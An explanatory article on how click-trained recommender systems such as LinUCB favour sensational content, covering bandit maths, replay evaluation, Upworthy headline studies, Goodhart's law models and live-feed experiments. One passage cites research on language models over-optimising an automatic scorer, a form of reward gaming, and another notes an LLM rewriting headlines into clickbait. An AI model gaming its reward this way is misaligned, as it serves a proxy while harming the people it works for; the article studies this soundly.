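# Recommender systems that maximise clicks: why they promote sensational content and how human monitoring catches it

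## How a recommender system learns to maximise clicks

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. News homepages, social media feeds and video sites use recommender systems because they hold far more material than a visitor could look through, and editors couldn't lay out a separate page for each of several million people. Most recommender systems record what people did with earlier items, use that record to estimate what the next visitor will do, and put the items with the best estimates at the top. A system that learns only from clicks gets better at winning clicks, but may not improve in any other way. Sensational or shoddy articles can raise the click count just as articles that readers value do, and the click data doesn't show the difference.

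### One visit to a feed

LinkedIn's feed is a well-documented example. When one of the site's 1.2 billion members opens the page, software gathers a candidate pool, the posts the recommender can choose from at that moment. They come from several sources and include posts by the member's contacts and by strangers. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model that estimates how likely the member is to linger on, like, comment on or share each post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post, sorts the posts by their totals and then applies business rules to the sorted list.

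An impression is one showing of one item to one user. Engineers train the next version of the model on these impressions, each labelled with what the user did next. LinkedIn's engineers keep the impressions that drew a click and a random tenth of those that did not, and they update the model every day.

X, formerly Twitter, follows much the same sequence with more filtering. According to the documentation that X (2026) issued with the code of its For You feed, filters run before scoring and again after ranking. The first set removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. The second removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the August 2026 code, reports that the system gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35.

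A model can promote any article in the candidate pool that scores high enough, but no article outside it. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) explains that large companies commonly fill the pool by quota, giving each method of finding candidates a set number of places.

The model learns only from items that were shown to users, and its own earlier scores determined which items those were. An article that scored badly on its first morning may therefore never be shown often enough to get the clicks that would correct its score.

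### Clicks, and the goal behind them

Click-through rate, or CTR, is the number of clicks an item receives divided by its impressions. An article with 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions has a CTR of 5 per cent. Clicks are one form of engagement, a general term for recorded user behaviour that also covers time spent, shares and comments.

Site owners usually want clicks only as a means to some other goal. A newspaper may want well-informed readers who renew their subscriptions, but a computer cannot measure either outcome within seconds of showing an article, whereas it can count clicks. Engineers therefore train the system to maximise clicks as a proxy objective, which is a measurable quantity used in place of the owners' goal. A proxy-objective failure occurs when the proxy rises while the goal stagnates or falls.

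Sensational content is designed to provoke more curiosity, alarm, outrage or arousal than its substance warrants. Off-brand content breaks the publisher's own standards of subject, tone or quality. Both kinds can be accurate and legal. A headline announcing a minister's "astonishing" reply is sensational if the remark was mild, even when the transcript below it is accurate and lawful. A sound article about celebrity diets is off-brand on the homepage of a financial newspaper but suits a lifestyle magazine. Conversely, a misprinted inflation figure is false without being sensational, and a sober court report that names a protected witness can be true and still break the law. A fact-checker and a filter for unlawful posts would therefore let the minister's headline and the diet article through, even if both worked perfectly.

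### LinUCB, an algorithm that is paid in clicks

Modern ranking models are too large to follow by hand, but an older algorithm called LinUCB is small enough to describe in full, and it is rewarded only for clicks. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) designed it in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* and tested it on data from the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. The panel displayed four articles and featured one with a large picture. The algorithm's task was to choose the featured article for each visitor from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour.

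Li and colleagues treated choosing homepage articles as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds can learn about a machine only by playing it, which uses coins that could have gone into the machine that looks best so far. Here the articles are the machines. A click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives 0, so an article's average reward is its click-through rate (CTR). The bandit is "contextual" when the algorithm has some information about the visitor before it chooses.

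A recommender system exploits when it shows the article with the best estimated CTR, and explores when it shows a different one to learn about it. A system that only exploits can settle on a mediocre article because a better one happened to get few clicks at first, while a system that only explores never uses what it has learned. The simplest compromise, ε-greedy, shows the current favourite on most visits and a randomly chosen article on a fraction ε of them. Some of those random showings go to articles that hundreds of people have already ignored. LinUCB instead explores the articles it has the least information about.

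The researchers started with more than a thousand items of information per visitor: gender, age band, location and about 1,000 categories of past behaviour on Yahoo's sites. Using click records from September 2008, they grouped visitors with similar tastes into five clusters. They then described each visitor by six numbers, a degree of membership in each cluster (the five add up to one) and a constant, so the visitor profiles also came from earlier clicks. Articles had features too, including topic labels assigned by editors. The basic version of LinUCB doesn't use these features and keeps separate records for each article. A "hybrid" version adds 36 combinations of user and article features that all articles share, so a click on one article also adjusts the estimates for others.

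The basic algorithm describes each visitor by a list of features, x. For each article it keeps a list of coefficients θ, one per feature, and estimates the probability of a click as x'θ, the sum of each feature multiplied by its coefficient. The coefficients come from ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear formula that keeps the coefficients close to zero when there is little data. The algorithm computes them from two running totals per article. The matrix A starts with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and accumulates the features of everyone who has seen the article. The list b starts at zero and accumulates the features of those who clicked. The coefficients are then θ = A⁻¹b.

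An estimate built on six impressions deserves little trust. LinUCB measures how little with √(x'A⁻¹x), a quantity that is large when few visitors resembling this one have seen the article and that shrinks as more of them do. For every article in the pool the algorithm computes

score = x'θ + α√(x'A⁻¹x)

and it shows the article with the highest score. The letters UCB stand for "upper confidence bound". The score is an optimistic figure, roughly the highest click rate that the data so far leave plausible, and α sets the degree of optimism. Theory supplies a value for α, about 2.4 for 95 per cent confidence, but Li and colleagues warned that it may be needlessly large in practice. They tried a range of values on one day's traffic and picked from the results, so the algorithm's appetite for exploration was itself tuned to clicks.

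After showing an article, the algorithm adds xx' (the table of products of every pair of features) to that article's A, whether or not the visitor clicked. It adds x to b only if the visitor clicked.

This example round uses invented numbers and only two clusters, business readers and sport readers, and leaves out the constant. The visitor is 0.8 business and 0.2 sport, so x = (0.8, 0.2). The pool holds a report on interest rates and a new gallery of celebrity photographs. Ninety-nine pure business readers have seen the report and 10 clicked; 24 pure sport readers have seen it and one clicked. The diagonal of each item's A starts at (1, 1), so the report's is now (100, 25). Its b is (10, 1), and its θ is (10/100, 1/25), or (0.10, 0.04). The gallery has had three impressions in each cluster and no clicks, so the diagonal of its A is (4, 4) and its θ is (0, 0). The value of α is 0.5.

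| | Interest-rate report | Photo gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated click rate, x'θ | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.088 | 0 |
| Uncertainty, √(x'A⁻¹x) | √(0.64/100 + 0.04/25) = 0.089 | √(0.64/4 + 0.04/4) = 0.412 |
| Score | 0.088 + 0.5 × 0.089 = 0.133 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.412 = 0.206 |

The gallery gets the place, although nobody has ever clicked on it. If this visitor ignores it too, its uncertainty for similar visitors falls to 0.381 and its score to 0.191, still higher than the report's. After nine such visitors in a row have ignored it, its score is down to 0.130 and the report takes the place. If the first visitor clicks, the gallery's estimated click rate for such visitors rises from zero to 0.145 and its score to 0.336. With a more cautious α of 0.2, the report would have ranked first from the start, with a score of 0.106 against the gallery's 0.082. None of the numbers in the table depends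 on what either article is about.

### Testing the algorithm on old traffic

Li and colleagues measured LinUCB's performance without running it on the live page. This is difficult because a log records how a visitor reacted to the article shown, but not how they would have reacted to the others. An article's past CTR is not a reliable substitute. Suppose an earlier system had shown the interest-rate report only to business readers. The report would have a high CTR in that system's log, and an estimate based on it would greatly overstate the performance of a new algorithm that showed the report to everybody.

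Randomisation removes the problem. In May 2009 Yahoo set aside a random share of visits and showed each of those visitors an article chosen at random from the pool. The researchers then replayed this log one visit at a time. At each visit, the algorithm under test received the visitor's features and picked an article. If its pick matched the article the visitor had seen, the algorithm received the recorded click or non-click as its reward and updated its totals. Otherwise, the researchers discarded the visit without updating the algorithm.

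If each of the K articles in the pool was equally likely to be shown, the algorithm's pick matches the article shown with probability 1/K, regardless of the visitor or the algorithm. The matched visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits. Provided that visits are independent and come from a stable population, the CTR on the matched visits is an unbiased estimate of the CTR the algorithm would have had live. Replay discards all other visits, which with 20 articles in the pool means an average of 19 in every 20.

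The researchers tuned each algorithm on the events of 1 May and compared them on a later week's log of more than 33 million events. LinUCB got 12.5 per cent more clicks than an ε-greedy bandit that ignored context. Compared with choosing articles at random, the ε-greedy bandit got about 60 per cent more clicks and LinUCB about 80 per cent more. These figures are for the larger share of traffic in the researchers' intended setup, where the page always shows the article with the highest current estimated click rate, while the algorithm explores other choices on a smaller share of visitors.

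Most of the 12.5 per cent gain came from using information about the visitor. An ε-greedy algorithm with the same visitor features gained 10.8 per cent over the baseline, while a bandit with an uncertainty bonus and no features gained nothing. The bonus helped more when data were scarce. When the algorithms could learn from only 1 per cent of the events, hybrid LinUCB beat the baseline by 20.1 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for ε-greedy with the hybrid features.

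A companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), tested how closely replay matches live traffic. It took the sequence of articles that a working algorithm had featured over ten days in November 2009, replayed it against about 40 million randomised events from the same days, and found daily click rates very close to the live ones. It also compared three learning algorithms. Their live figures were affected by business rules that the logs did not record, such as an instruction to show a given article during a given period. These rules shifted the totals from day to day but affected the algorithms to a similar degree, so the comparison between algorithms remained valid.

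News articles stay in circulation for between a few hours and two days, and their CTR falls as they age. Because replay discards most visits, an algorithm under test gathers only a twentieth of the experience it would have gathered live before an article expires. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) suggests that this lack of experience is the most likely reason an algorithm that ignored context won a contest judged by replay on Yahoo data. If so, replay understates the advantage of algorithms with more to learn, and LinUCB's live gain could have been somewhat larger than 12.5 per cent.

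### What large feeds use now

LinUCB is now outdated. It used six numbers to describe each visitor, whereas the LinkedIn model that Hertel and colleagues describe processes up to 1,000 of a member's most recent impressions, each paired with what the member did. It does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. In A/B tests, which split live users at random between the old version and the new, the model raised time spent by 2.10 per cent and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52 per cent. X ranks posts with a transformer adapted from its Grok-1 language model. On YouTube, *PLUM* (2025) compared a language model that generates the candidates for ranking with the retrieval model that supplied most impressions at the time.

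The pipeline has kept its stages even as the models inside them have changed. *TGR* (2026) replaces one stage at a time with a generative model and leaves the existing safety and business-rule filters in place. Exploration also remains part of the pipeline. The X code that JOPR examined can lift one little-seen post from a small account to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The code also includes a bandit algorithm for choosing that post, but it is off by default.

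The reward has changed more, because large feeds now predict many actions and weigh them together, with the click as one term among others. X's documentation lists fifteen, including clicking, replying, choosing "not interested" and reporting the post, and the last two count against the post. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 13 August 2026 X released the code that affects a post's visibility. The release included the working weights, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), whose title translates as "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like". The weights apply to predicted probabilities, so one copied link does not count as much as 40 likes. All of these quantities still record or predict what people do on the screen.

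### What the reward leaves out

Li and colleagues aim for long-term user satisfaction, but their algorithm receives a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Clicks are a reasonable substitute because nobody can measure long-term satisfaction before the next visitor arrives. However, this means the algorithm can learn only what gets clicks.

The algorithm counts clicks and takes no account of accuracy. If 6 per cent of visitors click on a false article and 5 per cent click on a correct one, the algorithm will favour the false one. It also ignores what happens after the click. A reader who finishes an article with pleasure and a reader who closes it after three seconds, annoyed at having fallen for the headline, each add 1 to the total. The paper does use "regret" as a technical term, but it means the clicks an algorithm lost by not always choosing the article most likely to be clicked, not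 a reader's regret at having clicked.

Editors picked by hand every article in the pool from which the Yahoo algorithm chose, and this was the only way the publisher's standards affected its choices. Li and colleagues considered larger pools that software might fill, and discussed the change as a problem of scale, because the algorithm would have fewer clicks to learn from for each article. Filling the pool with software would also have removed the only step at which anyone judged whether an article belonged on the page, and LinUCB's formula has no term that could replace that judgement.

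The system does not account for whether readers return, because its mathematics treats each visit as an independent draw from a fixed population. Under that assumption, today's choice of article cannot affect who comes tomorrow. Real readers who feel cheated may stop coming. They then produce no more impressions, and the model keeps learning from the clicks of the people who stayed.

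## Why maximising clicks selects sensational material

Training on clicks can serve readers poorly because the articles that get the most clicks are not always the ones people are most glad to have read. There are four reasons for this. Readers click before they have read the article. Picking the top scorers from a large pool favours items whose click appeal exceeds their worth. People often want something on impulse that they would not want on reflection. Publishers who depend on the traffic learn what attracts it and produce more of it.

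### The click comes before the reading

A visitor deciding whether to click has seen a headline and usually a picture, but not the article. Suppose a recommender shows each of two items 1,000 times, with these invented results:

| | Sensational item | Sober item |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 6% | 4% |
| Clicks | 60 | 40 |
| Share of clickers who are satisfied | 30% | 80% |
| Satisfied readers | 18 | 32 |
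| Disappointed readers | 42 | 8 |

The sensational item gets 50 per cent more clicks but satisfies 14 fewer people. It would need a CTR of nearly 11 per cent to satisfy as many readers as the sober item, yet a click ranking places it first as soon as its CTR passes 4 per cent. The number of satisfied readers depends on both the CTR and the share of clickers who are satisfied, but the click log contains only the CTR. A million further impressions would make the 6 per cent CTR estimate more precise without providing any information about the 30 per cent satisfaction rate.

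Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 to spread socially minded stories, built its business on the gap between what a headline reveals and what the article contains. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes one of its founders' early successes, a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". It drew 17 million views under a new caption, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". Upworthy later tested headlines systematically. Editors commonly had to propose 25 for a story, and the site showed each visitor in the test one of the most promising few at random. *LOLA* (2024), which uses data from these tests to develop a headline-testing algorithm, notes that the content of the article had no effect on whether people clicked.

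### Negative words in Upworthy's headlines

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used Upworthy's archive of 32,487 experiments, dating from January 2013 to April 2015, to test whether negative words in headlines attract clicks. They used a small pilot sample to fix their hypotheses and methods before receiving the main data. After discarding tests with only one headline, they had 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million impressions. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary; the most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". They then compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and complexity.

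In relative terms, each additional negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the CTR by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. The average CTR was 1.39 per cent, so one negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 impressions. According to *LOLA*, a typical version in these tests received 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks. A negative word would have added about one click, much less than the difference chance alone would produce between two identical headlines, so an editor looking at a single test could not have seen the effect. A recommender that shows a headline ten million times would gain some 3,200 clicks from one negative word.

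Words expressing sadness raised the click-through rate and words expressing joy lowered it, as Robertson and colleagues had predicted. Words expressing fear also lowered it, which they had not predicted, and words expressing anger had no clear effect. They suggest that fear and anger may influence what people share publicly more than what they read privately.

Negative words also account for only a small part of a headline's success. One test compared four headlines for a story about a little girl choosing between cartoon children. All four contained a negative word, but their CTRs ranged from 0.66 to 1.10 per cent. The winner, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me", didn't mention the cartoons.

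In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) applied a different analysis to the same archive. They compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair for the same article with the same picture, to find which features distinguished the winner. Negative words again helped, while positive words had no significant effect. A statistical model using all their features, including pronouns and length, picked the winner 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The study is a useful check on the method, but it is not a fresh replication because the readers were the same.

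Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, reported that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22 per cent, may not have assigned headlines to visitors at random. All dated from between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The likely cause was a cache, a store of ready-made copies of web pages, which showed every visitor the same headline for a while and then switched them all to the next. Matias (2024) reports that both teams studying negative words re-ran their analyses without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results.

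Another common trick is the "curiosity gap" headline, which withholds what the story is about. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier results comparing this style with plain summaries. It attracted readers in two, put them off in three and had no detectable effect in four. Their own analysis of 8,977 Upworthy experiments may explain why the results differ. They scored each headline by how concrete its words were, on a scale where "tomato" rates 5 and "idea" 1.62. A more concrete headline got more clicks when the headlines in a test were very vague, but fewer when they were already very concrete. Maximising clicks therefore leads to headlines that reveal part of the story and withhold the rest, rather than to ever vaguer ones.

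Outside Upworthy, the evidence on negativity is mixed. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts got about 15 per cent fewer reactions and 13 per cent fewer comments than other posts, but the number of shares did not differ significantly. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that when people post links to news articles themselves, they tend to share negative ones more.

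The Facebook and Upworthy results can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Upworthy tested different wordings for the same story, whereas the Facebook study compared posts about different events, such as plane crashes and cup finals, which differ in more than wording. The Facebook study also counted reactions and comments rather than clicks, and those totals depend on how many people Facebook showed each post to. The Upworthy experiments are stronger evidence about cause, but they cover one site more than a decade ago, and its headlines drew fewer clicks over the years, perhaps because the style had lost its novelty. A negative word also doesn't necessarily make a headline sensational, since "Bank was wrong on inflation" may be a fair summary of the story.

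### How selection widens the gap

Even a weak link between sensationalism and clicks can have a large effect when a system picks only the items most likely to be clicked. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists at least four mechanisms behind the law. The simplest, "regressional" Goodhart, arises whenever the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but some will play worse than the coach expected.

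A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose an item's click appeal is the sum of its value to the reader, V, and its sensational pull, S, where zero means average for both. Suppose also that V and S are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve), with standard deviations of 1 and 2, so sensational pull varies twice as much between items as value does.

The variances of independent quantities add, so click appeal has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the item with the most click appeal in a pool of 1,000 has an expected appeal of 3.24 × 2.24, or about 7.2. Because the variables are normal, each part's expected contribution is proportional to its variance. Value contributes one fifth of the total, about 1.4, and sensational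 pull contributes four fifths, about 5.8.

The item with the most click appeal is still better than average, so clicks do carry information about value. But its value is less than half that of the most valuable item in the same pool, which has an expected value of 3.2.

| Items in the pool | Value of the top item by click appeal | Its sensational pull | Value of the most valuable item |
|---|---|---|---|
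| 10 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 4.9 |

With a larger pool, readers get a somewhat better item and a far more sensational one, and the value they miss grows from 1.8 in a pool of 1,000 to 2.7 in a pool of a million. Under these assumptions, choosing from a larger pool never makes the chosen item worse for readers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an automatic scorer, gives the general result that true quality keeps rising with the proxy when the noise is independent and normally distributed. In its experiments, however, quality rose and then fell, so at least one assumption must have failed or another mechanism must have been at work.

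Value and sensational pull may not be independent. They could be negatively correlated, perhaps because newsrooms that spend time on eye-catching headlines have less time for reporting. If the correlation is ρ, the expected value of the top item in a pool of 1,000 is 3.24 × (1 + 2ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ). A correlation of −0.25 reduces it from 1.4 to 0.8. At −0.5 it is zero, the same as for an item chosen at random. At −0.75 it is −1.1, which is below average, and a larger pool lowers it further. The top item's expected sensational pull stays between 5.6 and 5.8 at all these correlations.

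The assumption of a bell curve could also be wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also model the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and prove that the outcome depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the measure loses its usefulness very slowly. If extreme discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and raising the measure further does harm. By their rough rule for thick-tailed cases, safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995 between measure and goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and construct a thick-tailed example in which over-optimisation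 also occurs.

Nobody has measured how often sensationalism raises click rates by an extreme amount. Click rates at Upworthy were very uneven. Half the headlines had a rate below 1.07 per cent and 99 per cent had one below 6 per cent, but the highest rate was 14.89 per cent. This pattern would worry El-Mhamdi and Hoang if sensationalism produced the highest rates, but a few exceptionally good stories could also have produced them.

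El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose choices gradually change what its user likes. Even this very simple simulation can produce the harmful form of Goodhart's law, and they argue that tests on fixed datasets cannot reveal this harm. The replay method that Li and colleagues used on Yahoo's logs is such a test.

### Impulse and considered preference

Clicks may mislead even when the headline is honest and the reader knows what the article contains. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host, who sees only how much the guest eats, might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right response.

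Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. "System 2" looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The user works through a stream of posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to system 2, but takes time the user could have spent on something else worth W. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. But with probability p, the item also appeals to system 1, and the user then moves on to the next one without stopping to think. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

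A visit thus has two phases. System 2 wants 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user would like to leave but stays for as long as items keep catching system 1. This adds p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. For a user who visits at all,

expected items consumed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the second figure would be negative, the user stays away, and consumption is zero. A higher p always lengthens the visit and always reduces its benefit, as long as the other quantities stay the same. Here are three feeds with v = 2 and W = 1:

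| | Original feed | More moreish feed | Feed with longer-lasting interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| p | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Items consumed | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Net benefit | 5 | 1 | 9 |

The second and third feeds produce visits of the same length. An engineer who tested either against the original would see consumption rise by 80 per cent and call it a success, even though one change removed four fifths of the benefit to users and the other nearly doubled it.

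If the engineer keeps raising the moreishness of the second feed, visits lengthen to ten items when p reaches 0.83, but the user's net benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises consumption always leaves the user with no net benefit. They connect the sudden exit with people who delete an account "cold turkey" after using it heavily.

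Making a feed more moreish can benefit users if more moreish items are also more enjoyable. Suppose that v = 2 + p. As p increases from 0, the net benefit rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at p = 0.90, while engagement rises throughout. An operator can therefore improve a feed for some time by following engagement, but visit length will not show when the improvement stops.

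Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. The harm comes from inferring what users want from what they do, so a well-meaning company could cause it as easily as a greedy one. The model is theoretical and concerns how long users stay rather than which headline they choose. It applies to clicks to the extent that people click on headlines quickly and without thinking.

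### Publishers write for the algorithm

Recommenders can also change which articles publishers produce, because publishers watch their traffic. Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, described one case in *Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone on reviving the web's homepage*, a 2026 episode of the site's Decoder podcast. When The Verge launched in 2011, Yahoo's homepage was its first major source of traffic. Patel asked which stories would be featured there and was always told he would never know. His staff analysed the data and found, he said, that Yahoo's algorithm "loved stories about fish". They started holding "Fish Fridays", when they looked for stories about fish technology, and these brought in traffic.

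Patel told this anecdote years later and without figures. As far as his account shows, nobody at Yahoo had decided to reward fish, and no reader had asked The Verge for more of them. The staff noticed from outside that the algorithm favoured fish, and supplied them. Fish are harmless, but a newsroom that found the same advantage in outrage could have acted on it just as quickly. Patel concluded that a publication should not depend on such traffic, because the algorithm that provides it will eventually go away.

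Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this kind of adaptation as a game. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into "gaming tricks" such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they refuse any item that would leave them worse off than going elsewhere. The platform shows each user the most engaging item they will accept.

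In one version of the model, a user's benefit is quality − tricks/t + α, where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the benefit from an item made with no effort. If t = 2 and α = 1, a creator who uses 4 units of tricks must supply 1 unit of quality to keep this user, and one who uses 10 units must supply 4. Creators competing for attention therefore add tricks and just enough quality to keep the user from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users are alike and tricks take effort, items with more tricks have at least as much quality as those with fewer. This explains why good articles also carry clickbait headlines.

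It also means that much of the quality only compensates users for the annoyance. Immorlica and colleagues show that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than picking at random from the items they would accept. Random choice gives creators no reason to use tricks, so users at least keep α. Once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, although by definition it produces the most engagement from a fixed set of items.

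Immorlica and colleagues have weaker evidence from real feeds. In a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, posts whose authors seemed angrier had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. They treat likes as a sign of quality, but likes are also a form of engagement, so the result may only show that anger attracts likes.

Adapting headlines to attract clicks takes less work now than when Upworthy's editors wrote 25 headlines by hand. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to rewrite neutral headlines to be more engaging. The rewrites tended to use curiosity gaps, exaggeration and provocative questions when the clickbait control was off. They were still engaging with it on, but more restrained and informative. A publisher paid by the click has an incentive to leave the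 control off if the less restrained rewrites win more clicks.

### Is it paternalism to call this a failure?

Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that people's choices show what they want. Clicks are voluntary, so if 60 visitors in 1,000 choose a celebrity gallery and 40 choose a report on interest rates, one can argue that more of them want the gallery, and that a critic who calls this a failure is substituting his own taste for theirs. Counting clicks is also democratic in that everyone's click counts the same, while an editor's judgement gives a few people's tastes a great deal of weight. This is a good argument against objecting to celebrity photographs in themselves.

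It is much weaker where the headline misleads. The 42 disappointed readers in the first example chose a headline and got an article they didn't like. They judged the article by their own standards, so an operator who considers their judgement is deferring to them.

The harder case is a reader who knew what an article contained, clicked anyway and later wished he hadn't. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that his considered judgement should count over his click. A defender of clicks can reply that people flatter themselves on reflection, and that someone who says he wants more coverage of trade policy may only want to be the sort of person who does. Kleinberg and colleagues point to experiments in which people induced to give up social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. This is evidence against the idea that heavy use always reflects a real benefit, but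 it is weak evidence about any particular kind of article. Kleinberg and colleagues want platforms to identify the content that people click on against their considered preferences, but they don't recommend banning it.

Off-brand content raises a different issue. A financial newspaper that keeps diet stories off its homepage is deciding what to publish under its own name, not protecting readers from themselves, and anyone who wants diet stories can find them elsewhere. Whether a click-maximising page has failed in this case depends on what its owners want. If they want only clicks, the proxy and the goal are the same, so there is no proxy-objective failure, whatever others think of the page.

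The simplest way to try to settle the dispute about readers is to ask a random sample of them, after they finish an article, whether they were glad they clicked. If sensational and sober items satisfy similar shares of their readers, the figures of 30 and 80 per cent in the first example are wrong and the defender of clicks is largely right. Some platforms already train their systems on such surveys, and experiments on social media feeds have compared what people engage with and what they say they want.

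People may give survey answers that sound respectable, so tests of behaviour would help too. A site could show half its visitors a plain one-sentence summary under each headline. If the sensational item lost its lead in clicks among these visitors, many of its clicks had come from people who didn't know what they would get. If it kept its lead, readers wanted it, at least at that moment. To separate impulse from considered preference, a site could let readers set the mix of their feed in advance, then check whether they asked for less of what they usually click on and whether they kept to the setting.

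If longer visits mean happier users, a change that lengthens visits should also bring people back more often. The most telling comparison would therefore track both over months. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for a group of users whose visits grow longer until they stop coming. The Upworthy archive can't be used to distinguish these outcomes, because it records clicks per headline and nothing about individual readers. Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how anyone felt while reading.

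## What experiments on live feeds have found

Since 2020, researchers have run large experiments on the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Bluesky and X (formerly Twitter). Most compare a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement with a chronological feed, which puts the newest post first. Engagement ranking raised the share of angry and hostile posts on Twitter and Bluesky. Its effects on people's opinions are smaller and less consistent, and there is little evidence so far that it makes people unhappier.

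Content, opinions and happiness are separate outcomes, and much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments comes from confusing them. Prevalence is the share of all impressions that go to a given kind of content. An algorithm amplifies that content when its prevalence is higher in the ranked feed than in the comparison feed. If angry posts make up 20 per cent of a chronological feed and 30 per cent of a ranked one, the ranking has amplified them by half. Measuring this amplification does not show whether the extra anger changes readers' opinions or harms them. A reader can come to dislike the other party more while enjoying the feed, or can feel worse after using it without changing how they vote.

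### Anger and hostility on Twitter

Users choose whom to follow, so a feed full of angry posts doesn't by itself show that the algorithm favours them. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links on other sites, after critics had for years blamed YouTube's recommendations. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recount this history in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* and present an audit of Twitter designed to account for users' own choices.

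Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the leaning and whether the tweet attacked the other side. Some people took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

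| Participants' rating | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
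| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings varied in the chronological feed. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Readers felt happier after the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and calmer, reasoning that platforms pick rankings that bring users back. The results were similar when OpenAI's language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

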